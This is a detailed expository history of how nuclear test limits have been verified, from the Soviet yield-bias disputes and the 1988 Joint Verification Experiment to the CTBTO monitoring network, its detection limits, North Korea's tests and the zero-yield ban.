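Seismologists could estimate the bias without knowing any Soviet yields. Surface waves mostly bypass the hot rock that weakens P-waves beneath Nevada. If a Soviet explosion and a Nevada explosion produce equal surface waves but the Nevada one produces weaker P-waves, the mantle has probably absorbed the difference. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, such comparisons put the offset between the sites at 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units. Measurements of heat flow and electrical conductivity also indicated unusually hot rock under the western United States.

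Nearly all of this evidence was indirect, and the correction was an average of different researchers' estimates. Government panels of seismologists repeatedly recommended a larger correction, and officials raised it several times in the decade before 1988.

Some critics thought the correction was political. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, made this argument in *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* in March 1984. It said the Carter administration introduced the correction in 1977 instead of challenging the Soviet Union directly, and so lowered its estimates for tests that American specialists had put at around 300 kt. Those earlier estimates do not show that the Soviets had cheated, because a legal 150 kt test in the illustration reads as 300 kt if the correction is about 0.25 too small.

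### The charge of likely violation

In March 1987 President Reagan reported to Congress that a number of Soviet tests were "a likely violation of legal obligations" under the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. Neither country had ratified it, but unless they renounced it, international law barred them from doing anything that would defeat its purpose.

According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the suspicion arose because several explosions at Shagan River had much larger magnitudes than American tests of 150 kt, and because the largest Soviet explosions there grew after roughly the first two years of the treaty.

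The first observation depends on the bias correction. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blamed the accusations of cheating on a failure to account properly for differences between the test sites. Lynn Sykes, a seismologist at Columbia University, and his colleagues used a correction of 0.35 to calculate the yields of the six largest explosions in eastern Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986. Their P-wave estimates ranged from 140 to 176 kt and averaged 153 kt. Including surface waves lowered the average to 150 kt, but they had surface-wave measurements for only two of the six explosions. They had also chosen 0.35 to make the P-waves agree with the surface waves, so the averages could not confirm the correction.

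The second observation was harder to dismiss, because analysts can compare explosions at a single site without knowing the bias. The Heritage Foundation relied on such comparisons. If the early tests had already reached 150 kt, the later ones must have exceeded it, but nobody outside the Soviet Union knew how large the early tests were. The Office of Technology Assessment notes that Soviet testing in Kazakhstan had followed a similar pattern in the two years before the treaty, and that the Soviets might have moved their larger tests there from Novaya Zemlya.

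The Office of Technology Assessment found it more useful to look at all the tests together. With a correction below 0.35, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had best estimates above 150 kt. The same method put about as many American tests above the limit. In February 1987, a month before Reagan's report, Milo Nordyke of the Livermore laboratory told a Senate committee that its statistical studies showed that Soviet testing was consistent with a 150 kt limit. Livermore was an unlikely defender of Soviet conduct, since its own researchers had argued that nobody could verify a complete ban. The Office reached the same conclusion in 1988, finding that all the estimates lay within the 90 percent range expected if no test had exceeded 150 kt.

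The Office also reported an argument that Soviet behaviour suggested the country had not been cheating. By 1987 the Soviet Union had offered to let Americans calibrate the Kazakh site. Seismologists could apply the calibration to old records as well as new ones, so it could have helped expose any past cheating.

### What a factor of two means at 150 kt

American officials usually said that their estimates of Soviet yields had an uncertainty factor of two. This meant that the true yield should lie between half and twice the best estimate 95 times out of 100. For tests measured at 150 kt, the range is 75 to 300 kt, but half of the true yields would lie between 118 and 191 kt.

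Robert Barker, who led the American delegation in the testing talks, told Senate committees in early 1987 that a Soviet test measured at 150 kt might be as large as 300 kt. The Office of Technology Assessment called such statements misleading. Five percent of cases fall outside the range of uncertainty, and in half of those the yield is underestimated, so a 300 kt explosion has about a 1 in 40 chance of registering as 150 kt or less. The chance that two such explosions would both register that low is 1 in 1,600, and for three it is 1 in 64,000. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan pointed out that a 300 kt test could also register as 450 kt, and Nordyke agreed that a country planning to cheat would have to consider this.

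The same arithmetic explains why legal tests sometimes looked illegal. If the Soviet Union set off 20 devices at exactly 150 kt, there would be a 92 percent chance that at least one would register as 225 kt or more. The Office thought a reading of about 180 to 190 kt would be needed to conclude that a violation had probably taken place.

The odds of 1 in 1,600 and 1 in 64,000 apply only if the measurement errors are independent. But the Office of Technology Assessment also says that most of the uncertainty about Soviet yields came from the uncalibrated test site, and an error in the bias correction shifts every estimate in the same direction. If the correction had been too large, all Soviet tests would have looked too small, and a second or third large test would have been only a little more likely than the first to expose the cheating. Soviet officials could have exploited this deliberately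 only if they knew how far off the American correction was. They knew their own yields, so they could have worked this out if they learned what correction the Americans used.

More kinds of seismic wave can reduce the random error. At the Nevada site, P-waves alone gave an uncertainty factor of 1.45. A surface wave called Lg, which travels through the crust, gave 1.74. The seismic moment, another measure of a source's strength, gave 2.13. When the errors are independent, the combined factor F follows from

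1/(ln F)² = 1/(ln 1.45)² + 1/(ln 1.74)² + 1/(ln 2.13)² = 12.25

where ln is the natural logarithm. The result is F = 1.33, the figure that Pentagon researchers obtained when they combined the three measurements. Even the two poorer methods help, because they rarely err in the same direction as the P-waves by the same amount.

The table uses the Office's uncertainty factors to compare the methods available in 1988.

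| Method | Uncertainty factor | 95 percent range for a reading of 150 kt |
|---|---|---|
| Distant stations, official American figure for Soviet tests | 2 | 75–300 kt |
| Distant stations, several kinds of wave, no calibration | 1.5 at best | 100–225 kt |
| The same after calibration of the site | 1.3 | 115–195 kt |
| Shock-wave measurement in a borehole, above 50 kt | 1.3 | 115–195 kt |
| Radiochemical analysis by the testing state | 1.1 | 136–165 kt |

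### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

A private environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, set up the first American seismic stations near the Soviet test site. On 28 May 1986 it signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put three stations near each country's main test site. American and Soviet scientists would staff them together and publish the data.

The Soviet Union was then observing a moratorium on nuclear tests, which lasted from August 1985 to February 1987. The agreement also provided for the Soviet Union to set off chemical explosions of known size near its test site, to help calibrate the site. One station clearly recorded a 10-ton explosion 255 km away while waves from a large earthquake near New Zealand were arriving.

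Analysts could not use a 10-ton chemical explosion to determine what magnitude a 150 kt nuclear test should have. But the stations gave Western seismologists data they had lacked on high-frequency waves. Their presence also showed that the Soviet government would now accept American scientists and instruments close to its main weapons test site, although in 1963 the governments had failed to agree even on unstaffed seismic stations.

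Congress also pressed the administration. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop funding tests above 1 kt if the Soviet Union observed the same limit and accepted American monitoring. The House dropped the measure when the administration agreed to send the treaties on weapon tests and peaceful explosions to the Senate, before Reagan's October summit in Reykjavik with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. Reagan submitted the treaties in January 1987, but the Senate did not approve them, partly because of doubts about measuring Soviet yields.

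### A cable in a borehole

The Reagan administration wanted to measure yields at the test site with CORRTEX, a system American scientists had developed in the mid-1970s. It measures the shock wave in the rock around the bomb instead of the much weaker seismic waves that reach distant stations. For the first few thousandths of a second, the pressure is so high that the rock behaves like a fluid, so physicists call this a hydrodynamic measurement.

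The measurement has four steps:

1. Technicians drill a second hole beside the one that holds the bomb, about 10 metres away for a yield near 150 kt, and lower an electrical cable into it to below the depth of the bomb.
2. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable and short-circuits it, starting at the point nearest the bomb and moving up towards the surface.
3. A recorder measures the length of undamaged cable at fixed intervals, which shows how fast the shock wave is expanding.
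4. Analysts compare the expansion with a formula based on earlier tests. A larger explosion drives the shock wave outward faster.

For a short interval, the radius of the shock wave depends mainly on the yield, although the type of rock still matters. The administration proposed to use measurements from that interval. The distance from the bomb has to be known precisely, because an error of one metre changes the estimate by about 50 kt near the treaty's limit. An oddly shaped bomb container can also distort the result, so the inspecting side needs some information about the device.

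CORRTEX avoided the mantle bias, but it required foreign technicians at the test site for every measurement, and the testing state had to tell them about the explosion well in advance. It could not detect a secret test, and it worked less well for small explosions. The Office of Technology Assessment suggested using it on a few explosions to calibrate the site. Distant stations could then estimate later yields about as accurately as CORRTEX could.

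### The Joint Verification Experiment

In July 1987 the Soviet Union proposed that each side measure one of the other's tests with both methods. Formal negotiations began that November, and in January 1988 teams of scientists visited each other's test sites to prepare. The two governments carried out the Joint Verification Experiment later that year, with an American test called Kearsarge in Nevada on 17 August and a Soviet test at Shagan River on 14 September.

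Sykes and Ekstrom, in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations for the Soviet Joint Verification*, estimated the Soviet yield from calibration curves that predated the experiment. Combining body waves and surface waves gave 113 kt, very close to the measurements made at the site. An analyst who treated a 113 kt explosion at Balapan as if it had taken place in Nevada's wet tuff would have estimated its yield at about 360 kt.

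One explosion could not show how much seismic estimates vary from test to test. Sykes and Ekstrom give their result an uncertainty factor of 1.28 at the 68 percent level, or about 1.6 at the usual 95 percent level, which is a range of 70 to 183 kt. But the experiment was a good check on the bias, because even a single comparison would have revealed a large error in it. Sykes and Ekstrom concluded that the experiment supported their earlier findings on past Soviet tests and on compliance with the treaty.

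Joint calibration was useful for old tests because their seismic records still existed. Ringdal and Marshall (1989), for example, estimated yields from distant recordings of the explosions reported at Shagan River between 1965 and 1988. A more accurate relation between seismic magnitude and yield at the site could improve all of these estimates. Joint calibration might also suit agreements on AI.

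### What the 1990 protocol required

In June 1990 the two governments signed a new verification protocol to replace the one from 1974. The old protocol had obliged each side to report the yields of its calibration explosions but gave the other side no way to check them. The new one, which appears with the text of the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* (1974), provided for measurement at the test sites themselves. The rights depended on the planned yield:

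| Planned yield | What the other side could do |
|---|---|
| above 35 kt | receive notice at least 200 days before the test and inspect the site |
| above 50 kt | also measure the yield from a borehole and at designated seismic stations in the testing country |

On-site inspection meant checking the data that the testing side had supplied and the conditions of the test, such as the surrounding rock. For tests above 50 kt, the other side could carry out this inspection only if it gave up the borehole measurement. Each June, both governments had to say how many tests above 35 kt and how many above 50 kt they planned for the following year.

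The 50 kt level made monitoring from distant stations fairly easy. If a state declared a test below 50 kt and then exceeded 150 kt, the actual yield would be more than three times the declared one. Even with an uncertainty factor of two, the estimated yield of a 150 kt explosion would fall below 50 kt only about once in 1,000 times, if errors follow a normal distribution.

The protocol also guaranteed some measurements if a country held few large tests. In each of the first five years, a side that held fewer than two tests above 50 kt had to let the other measure two of its largest tests by the borehole method. From the sixth year, the guarantee fell to one test a year.

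The parties had to agree on how to verify any test above 35 kt in a cavity larger than 20,000 cubic metres. According to Hafemeister, fully decoupling a 1 kt explosion requires a cavity with a radius of 20 to 25 metres, so a spherical cavity of 20,000 cubic metres could fully decouple only 0.3 to 0.6 kt. The rule therefore covered even cavities far too small to fully decouple a 35 kt test.

The Senate approved the treaty in September 1990 by 98 votes to none, according to The Reagan Vision's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT)*. It entered into force on 11 December, more than 16 years after Nixon and Brezhnev signed it.

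### Whether the protocol met a technical need

The Reagan administration held that distant seismic stations were not accurate enough for effective verification. This position was technically reasonable, because seismologists could not fully remove the bias between the sites until they had a reliable yield for at least one large Soviet explosion. A yield supplied only by the Soviet Union would not have satisfied anyone who suspected it of cheating. One calibration might not have been enough either, since rock varies within a test site and the Soviet Union had a second site at Novaya Zemlya.

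The argument for using CORRTEX on every large test was weaker. Once a test site had been calibrated, yield estimates from distant seismic stations would have had an uncertainty factor of about 1.3, roughly the same as CORRTEX. The remaining seismic error would have been mostly random, so a country planning to cheat could not have counted on it. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that a calibrated site would not need continued borehole measurements.

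The Office also showed that the American standard had become stricter. In 1974 officials had accepted an uncertainty factor of two at the 90 percent confidence level, equivalent to about 2.3 (the Office says 2.5) at the 95 percent level they used later. By 1988 they were asking for 1.3, a figure many people thought they had chosen because CORRTEX could achieve it. The administration also regarded further limits on testing as contrary to American security interests for the foreseeable future, so it had little reason to settle quickly for a method that might make lower limits easier to verify. Better estimates alone were unlikely to satisfy it, although its doubts about seismology may have been sincere.

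The protocol did meet a political need. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the successful joint experiments with bringing about ratification. Hafemeister, who worked on the treaty's ratification, concluded from this treaty and two others that presenting technical issues early makes them much less political at the end. But relations between the superpowers had also improved greatly since 1987, so we cannot tell from the vote how many senators the measurements persuaded.

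The United States never used the new rights on a Soviet test. The rights applied only to tests held at least 200 days after the treaty entered into force, or from 29 June 1991, and by Hafemeister's count the last Soviet test was in 1990. The United States, which had demanded the protocol, continued testing until 1992, so the protocol could apply only to its own tests.

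## The International Monitoring System and what it can detect

The 1990 protocol let each superpower measure tests that the other had announced. A ban on all tests needs a network that can find unannounced explosions in any country. Seismologists in Geneva had been designing one since 1976, long before governments began negotiating the 1996 treaty.

### The Group of Scientific Experts

Sweden proposed a technical study group while governments were still arguing over whether a complete ban could be verified. The disarmament conference in Geneva, later called the Conference on Disarmament, set up the Group of Scientific Experts on 22 July 1976, according to a progress report to the Conference (1991). Most of its members were seismologists. They had to specify a worldwide network of stations, a way to exchange the data, and the facilities and money that data centres would need. They could do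 this work before governments agreed on a ban.

The group tried out its ideas in three technical tests. Console explains in *The GSE Story* that in the first, in 1984, countries mainly exchanged parametric data. These are numbers read off a seismogram, such as a wave's arrival time and amplitude. A data centre can locate an event from these numbers, but it cannot use them to check the readings or look for weak signals that somebody overlooked. In the second test, in 1991, countries also exchanged the recordings themselves.

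The third test, GSETT-3, was a working prototype of the treaty's seismic network. North and Stead's *The GSETT-3 Experiment and the Prototype International Data Center* dates its continuous operation from 1 January 1995 to 20 February 2000, when a permanent data centre in Vienna took over. Sixty countries took part, according to the group's report to the Conference on Disarmament. The prototype centre, near Washington, located about 50 events a day, almost all of them earthquakes or mining blasts. It also recorded the last French and Chinese tests before those countries signed the treaty in September 1996.

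So the network was already running while diplomats wrote the treaty. In 1958 the Geneva experts had designed their network from the records of a single underground nuclear explosion. Seismology was the most developed of the four technologies in the planned system, which Ringdal (1996) credits largely to the group's work.

### Stations and technologies

The treaty specifies 321 stations.

| Network | Stations | Main use |
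|---|---|---|
| Seismic, primary | 50 | detecting and locating underground explosions |
| Seismic, auxiliary | 120 | refining the location and nature of events already detected |
| Radionuclide | 80 | finding radioactive particles and, at 40 stations, xenon gas |
| Infrasound | 60 | detecting explosions in the atmosphere |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | detecting explosions under water |

The system will have 337 facilities, including 16 radionuclide laboratories. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), which runs it from Vienna, had certified three stations by October 2000. By February 2026 it had certified 307 facilities, according to its head, Robert Floyd (CTBTO, 2026). Certification means that a station meets the organisation's technical requirements and that others can trust its data. CTBTO's *HA08 North repaired* reports that the hydroacoustic network reached full coverage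 for the first time.

The primary seismic stations send their data continuously to the data centre in Vienna. Many are arrays, which can show the direction a signal came from. The auxiliary stations, which their host countries pay for, also record continuously but send only the segments the centre requests.

The auxiliary stations do not improve the network's detection limit, because the centre asks for their data only after the primary stations have found an event. The National Academy of Sciences pointed out in 2002 that the system would detect smaller events if the auxiliary stations reported continuously, although computers would then have many more signals to sort. As in 1958, the limit depends partly on how large a network governments choose to run.

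Stations send their data with information that shows whether anyone has tampered with the sensor or the transmission. This addresses the West's 1958 objection to instruments that the monitored state ran alone.

### From signal to bulletin

A seismic signal passes through several stages before governments receive a reviewed report. CTBTO's *International Data Centre* describes the automatic stages:

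1. Computers search each station's data for signals and work out which signals came from the same event.
2. About an hour after the event, they issue a first list based on primary seismic and hydroacoustic stations.
3. They request data from selected auxiliary stations, add infrasound, and issue a second list after about four hours.
4. They add late data and issue a third list after about six hours.

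Analysts then correct the third list and publish the Reviewed Event Bulletin. They currently aim to publish it within ten days, and the target will fall to 48 hours when the treaty enters into force. *Insights on Manually Added Events by IDC Analysts* (2023) reports that analysts add about 20 percent of the events in their reviewed list by hand, because the computers had not put them on the third list.

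The centre next screens out events that look natural or otherwise non-nuclear, such as an earthquake that was clearly too deep to be a bomb. Villagrán, Mialle and Graham, who work at the centre, expect results like these:

| Result of screening | Share of events |
|---|---|
| Screened out | 32% |
| Not considered, because the magnitude is below 3.5 | 35% |
| Too little data | 19% |
| Considered but not screened out | 14% |

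The last group contains events that the standard criteria could not rule out as tests, but that does not make them suspected tests. More than half of all events get no result because they are too small or the data are too poor.

The treaty leaves the member states, not the centre, to judge whether an event was a nuclear explosion. They can use any other evidence they have.

### Showing that an explosion was nuclear

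An atmospheric test scatters radioactive products as fine particles. The National Research Council considered it very likely that the system would detect such a test in most parts of the world, even if its yield were below one ton. The rock around an underground test traps most of these particles, so analysts look for xenon, a gas that does not react with the rock. Changes in air pressure can draw xenon up through cracks for weeks or months.

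Nuclear reactors and plants that make medical isotopes release radioactive xenon, as bombs do, so detecting it does not by itself prove a nuclear test. Analysts measure four forms of xenon and compare their proportions, which differ between a bomb and most other sources. The forms decay at different rates, so their ratio also gives an approximate date. Meteorologists use weather models to trace the air back to its possible sources. If the place and date match a seismic event, the case for a nuclear test becomes strong.

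Stations can miss the radioactive gas from a nuclear explosion if the rock holds it or the wind carries it past all of them. Other sources, such as medical isotope reactors, also cause false alarms. The data centre ranks particle and gas samples from 1 to 5 by how well they fit a nuclear explosion, and these other sources push a few samples a year to level 5.

Diplomats included xenon monitoring in the treaty before anyone had proved it in a worldwide network. It was so new that they required it at only half of the radionuclide stations. An international experiment began to test the equipment in 1999, three years after the treaty opened for signature. At the start there was one prototype technology, and by 2012 three companies had produced equipment that met the requirements.

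### How small an explosion the system can detect

The system's planners had a detection limit of about one kiloton in mind, although no document formally required it. Most of their experience was with distant stations. They expected regional waves to help with smaller explosions, but it became clear only later that these waves would allow monitoring well below a kiloton.

The table gives the limits for tamped explosions in hard rock. For the Academies, detection means that at least three stations record the event.

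| Estimate | Region | Magnitude (mb) | Yield where waves travel well | Yield where they travel poorly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Academy of Sciences, 2002, forecast for the complete network | most of Europe, Asia and northern Africa | about 3.0–3.25 | 0.03–0.06 kt | not given |
| National Research Council, 2012, with 38 primary stations in 2007 | Asia, Europe and northern Africa | 3.4 | 0.09 kt | 0.22 kt |
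| National Research Council, 2012, with 38 primary stations in 2007 | whole world | 3.8 | 0.22 kt | 0.56 kt |
| CTBTO, 2026 | not specified | not given | about 0.5 kt | about 0.5 kt |

Seismic waves travel well through the old rock of North Korea, most of Russia and large parts of China, but poorly through Iran and much of Turkey. Seismic detection is weakest in the southern oceans, where hydrophones fill much of the gap.

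The 2012 result is higher than the 2002 forecast partly because the network was incomplete. Twelve of the 50 primary stations were not yet sending data in 2007, and the National Research Council expected the complete network to lower the detection limit in Asia by 0.1 or 0.2 magnitude units. This would bring the limit to about 0.06 or 0.07 kt where seismic waves travel well, close to the upper end of the forecast.

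The organisation itself gives a more cautious figure. On 6 February 2026 Floyd said that the system could detect explosions of about 500 tonnes or more. Eleven days later he said that it could identify events of that size as consistent with a nuclear test (CTBTO (2026)). He repeated the detection claim that summer (Floyd, in *Less testing was a choice*). Identifying a test is harder than detecting an explosion, which may explain part of the difference from the Academies' figures. The organisation's limit is close to the 0.56 kt that the National Research Council gave for unfavourable rock anywhere in the world, so it may be a level the organisation feels able to promise everywhere.

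### Compared with the networks of 1958 and 1963

The Geneva experts of 1958 expected their network, with 160 to 170 land posts, to identify most events of 5 kt or more. The modern system's detection limit is magnitude 3.4, and identification from distant stations usually requires another half unit. The resulting identification limit of magnitude 3.9 corresponds to about 0.3 kt where waves travel well and 0.7 kt where they travel poorly. The modern network can therefore identify explosions roughly 7 to 18 times smaller than the 1958 design could, with less than a third as many continuously reporting seismic stations on land. The limit can be lower where nearby stations record the event.

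The 1958 network was never built, but it would have performed about ten times better than the United States required by 1963. The 2012 detection limits for hard rock in Asia, Europe and northern Africa are 5 to 11 times lower than the 1 kt in granite that Carl Romney gave Congress in 1963. Analysts can use the modern system's seismic records to identify many of the small events for which the West had wanted inspections.

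### The tests of 1998 and North Korea's six tests

In May 1998 India and Pakistan carried out the first nuclear tests since the treaty opened for signature. More than 60 stations in the prototype network recorded India's test of 11 May, and as many recorded Pakistan's test of 28 May. More than 50 recorded a smaller Pakistani test on 30 May. India said it also carried out two sub-kiloton tests on 13 May, but the nearby stations that had clearly recorded the 11 May test detected nothing. The National Academy of Sciences concluded that any signals from 13 May were at least 500 times smaller than those of 11 May.

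The system detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. The table gives the body-wave magnitudes that the organisation's analysts measured, rounded to one decimal place. The yields are calculated from the magnitudes using the Balapan relation, because the National Research Council considers wave propagation from North Korea similar to that from eastern Kazakhstan.

| Date | Magnitude (mb) | Calculated yield |
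|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 4.1 | 0.3 kt |
| 25 May 2009 | 4.5 | 1.2 kt |
| 12 February 2013 | 4.9 | 4 kt |
| 6 January 2016 | 4.8 | 3 kt |
| 9 September 2016 | 5.1 | 7 kt |
| 3 September 2017 | 6.1 | 160 kt |

These yields are probably too low, because North Korea tested in tunnels deep under a mountain. Most published estimates for the 2017 test lie between about 100 and 250 kt. The range is wide partly because nobody outside North Korea has a reliable yield for calibrating the site. The Americans had the same problem at Semipalatinsk until 1988.

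North Korea's nuclear tests were fairly easy to detect. Even the smallest produced seismic waves about five times larger than the system's detection limit for Asia, and North Korea announced its tests instead of hiding them. However, the 2006 explosion was smaller than the one kiloton that the system's planners had aimed to detect, and the network was still incomplete at the time.

Showing that North Korea's explosions were nuclear was harder. In 2006 the system's station at Yellowknife in northern Canada detected xenon about two weeks after the test. In 2009 no station found radioactive gas that analysts could link to the explosion. In 2013 a station at Takasaki in Japan detected xenon 55 days after the test, when less than a thousandth of the original xenon-133 remained. After other tests, the wind may have carried the gas away from the stations, or the gas may have stayed inside the mountain.

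### What national and open networks add

The United States confirmed the 2006 test before the Canadian station did. An American aircraft collected air samples two days after the explosion, and within a week the Director of National Intelligence announced that the samples contained radioactive debris. In 2009, without such debris, the Director said only that North Korea had "probably" carried out a nuclear explosion. Unlike fixed stations, aircraft can fly to where forecasters expect the plume to be.

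National systems can also concentrate on a few countries. According to the National Research Council, monitoring of countries that concern the United States can detect events down to magnitude 2.8 at regional distances, equivalent to a yield of about 20 tons in hard rock, and down to magnitude 2.2 at known test sites. Satellites can reveal preparations for a test before there is any seismic signal. In 1977 the Soviet Union warned the United States of an apparent South African test site in the Kalahari desert that American intelligence had missed, and diplomatic pressure followed.

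The American monitoring system is largely classified, so the United States cannot always show other countries its evidence. The International Monitoring System gives every member state the same data and has stations in places where the United States could not easily put its own. The two systems share 22 seismic and three hydroacoustic stations.

Governments and universities run thousands of other seismometers, mostly to study earthquakes, and these provide a third source. Researchers used many of them to locate the North Korean tests of 2006 and 2009 more precisely. The instruments have also helped researchers study puzzling events such as a small earthquake under the Kara Sea, near Novaya Zemlya, in August 1997. The prototype centre published its bulletins openly, but since February 2000 the Vienna centre has given them to national data centres and restricted further distribution. Outside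 researchers therefore depend heavily on these open networks to check official claims.

In February 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test at its Lop Nor test site on 22 June 2020. *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (Landay, 2026) reports that an American official, Christopher Yeaw, cited a magnitude 2.75 signal at a station in Kazakhstan, 720 km away. The station belongs to the International Monitoring System, so Yeaw could cite it without revealing classified data. By the National Academy of Sciences' conversion, a tamped explosion of this magnitude in hard rock would have a yield of about 20 tons of TNT.

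That is one twenty-fifth of the organisation's stated limit. Floyd confirmed that the system had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, but said the data were not enough to determine their cause. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found no event at the site in open seismic databases. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, considers three explanations for why no nuclear explosion was reported: the signal was below the network's threshold, the data centre missed it, or nothing happened. One good station can record a signal far too weak to meet the three-station rule, but others then have little evidence for checking what it was.

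### On-site inspection

Under the treaty, any state party will be able to request an on-site inspection, using data from the International Monitoring System, its own national technical means or both. The 51 members of the Executive Council then have 96 hours to decide. At least 30 must vote in favour, so abstentions count against the request. The treaty sets no annual quota of inspections like the one Kennedy and Khrushchev failed to agree on, and the suspected state has no veto.

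Inspectors must arrive within six days of the request. They may search up to 1,000 square kilometres, five times the area the Soviet Union proposed in 1960. The search area may not extend more than 50 km in any direction. They report to the Council within 25 days, and a majority of its members can then stop the inspection. Otherwise it can last 60 days, and the Council can extend it by another 70.

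Floyd's coordinates for the two events of June 2020 are about 59 km apart, so a single inspection area could not have included both. Seismologists aim to locate events to within the permitted area with 90 percent confidence, which is hardest for small events that produce only regional waves.

Inspectors also have to work quickly, because much of the evidence disappears. They look for radioactive xenon and for argon-37, which forms when neutrons from the bomb hit calcium in the surrounding soil and rock. The half-life of xenon-133 is about five days, and that of argon-37 is 35 days. After an inspection lasting the full 130 days, almost no xenon-133 would remain, but about 8 percent of the argon-37 would.

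Nobody can order such an inspection yet, because only parties to a treaty in force can request one, and the Council that would vote on the request will not exist until the treaty takes effect. According to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), nine of the 44 states that must ratify first have not done so. Until they do, the organisation can collect and distribute monitoring data but cannot send inspectors to investigate an accusation such as the one about Lop Nor.

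### The exercise in Namibia

The organisation can still practise through large field exercises. It held these in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014, and scheduled a third for 10 October to 20 November 2026 in Namibia's Erongo Region. Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) reports that the organisation shipped about 150 tonnes of equipment and planned a temporary base in the coastal town of Swakopmund.

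Floyd described the exercise in an interview with a Russian newspaper, Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026). About 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, took part. An international team wrote the scenario and planted physical evidence, without using nuclear material. One group of participants acted as the inspectors, another as the inspected state, and others as the states that had requested the inspection.

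The inspectors had to search about 900 square kilometres, close to the largest area the treaty allows (Hartman, 2026, *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo*). An exercise on this scale can reveal problems with equipment, logistics and procedures that planners would miss on paper. But the Namibian government had agreed to it in advance, so the inspectors did not face a host with something to hide. An exercise also can't show whether 30 governments would vote for a real inspection.

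## The zero-yield ban and tests too small to detect

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which diplomats wrote in Geneva between 1994 and 1996, prohibits all nuclear explosions, including those far too small for its monitoring system to detect. The seismologists who planned that system aimed to detect explosions of about one kiloton.

### How the limit became zero

Most of the nuclear powers began the talks wanting to keep some very small tests, mainly to check the safety and reliability of their warheads. The limits they sought are usually reported as about 2 kg of TNT equivalent for the United States, 45 kg for Britain, 10 tons for Russia and 100 to 300 tons for France, although positions changed during the talks. China wanted an exemption for peaceful nuclear explosions.

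All four yields are below what the organisation in Vienna says it can detect even today, so these exemptions would not have made the treaty easier to verify. A network that misses a 50-ton explosion is no better for enforcing a 10-ton limit than a limit of zero. A threshold would also have required an accuser to prove how large an explosion was, which the superpowers had disagreed about for more than a decade under the 150 kt limit. Only a threshold of around a kiloton would have suited the instruments, and tests of that size help to develop new weapons.

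The technical case for exemptions weakened in August 1995. JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government, concluded that tests below 500 tons would add little to confidence in American warheads, much less than laboratory experiments and computer modelling would. Hafemeister notes that the 14 authors were unanimous and included four weapon designers. France and the United States announced that month that they would seek a complete ban.

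They had also promised a test ban. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 allows five states to have nuclear weapons and forbids them to its other members, which had long wanted an end to testing in return. In 1990 Mexico warned that continued testing would put the treaty's future beyond 1995 "in grave doubt". In May 1995 the members extended it indefinitely, without dissent, and set a goal of concluding a test ban no later than 1996. Hafemeister thinks the promise of a ban largely explains why the states without nuclear weapons agreed to the extension. A ban with exemptions that only nuclear powers could use would have honoured that promise poorly.

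Detection limits made a low threshold impossible to verify, so verification gave the negotiators no reason to choose one over a zero-yield ban.

The conference worked by consensus, and the talks ended without consensus on 9 August 1996, according to IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026). Supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3, with India, Bhutan and Libya against. The treaty can enter into force only after 44 named states have ratified it. According to Kommersant, these states have nuclear weapons or might be able to make them.

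### What counts as a nuclear explosion

The treaty does not define a nuclear explosion or contain the words "zero yield", so governments rely on a shared understanding of what it bans. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that the negotiating parties all understood the ban to cover any explosion that produces a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction. In a supercritical reaction, each round of splitting atoms sets off a larger one, so the energy release grows until the material blows itself apart. In a subcritical reaction, each round is smaller than the last and the reaction dies out.

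Subcritical experiments are therefore legal. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from the German foreign policy institute SWP, counts 34 American ones since 1992 and estimates the fission energy they release at about 0.1 milligrams of TNT equivalent.

An instrument beside the experiment can show which side of the boundary it fell on, but distant stations cannot. Experiments on both sides use chemical explosives to compress nuclear material, and just above the boundary the explosives can release more energy than the chain reaction. Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) reports that all five recognised nuclear powers interpret the ban the same way. But the treaty's text does not include that interpretation, so a government accused of a tiny test could dispute the definition as well as the evidence.

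### What a very small test can teach

Whether this gap matters depends on what a tester could learn without being caught. The table's first three rows follow Liang's summary of the National Research Council's 2012 report, and the last row follows Hafemeister. A boosted device uses a little fusion fuel to make fission more efficient, and a primary is the fission stage that sets off a hydrogen bomb.

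| Yield | What a state could use the test for |
|---|---|
| just above the supercritical boundary | safety tests, some questions about design codes, checking some unboosted fission designs |
| under 100 tons | safety tests, developing low-yield unboosted fission devices |
| 100 tons to 1 kt | improved implosion designs, checking some untested designs, proof tests of compact weapons |
| above 1 kt | full-scale boosted primaries and hydrogen bombs |

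The argument that countries learn little from small tests applies best to the United States. Together, the United States and the Soviet Union carried out 85 percent of all tests up to 1996, and their modern weapons depend on boosted primaries and fusion stages, which a test of a few tons cannot exercise at full scale. The JASON conclusion, which concerned an existing American stockpile, rested on the same reasoning.

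The American record also includes a counterexample. During the moratorium of 1958 to 1961, the United States came to suspect that one of its warhead designs was not one-point safe, meaning that an accident that set off the chemical explosive at one point might cause a nuclear explosion. A post on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money recounts that Eisenhower approved a series of tiny underground tests near Los Alamos, some of which produced a nuclear yield. The tests revealed the fault, and the designers corrected it.

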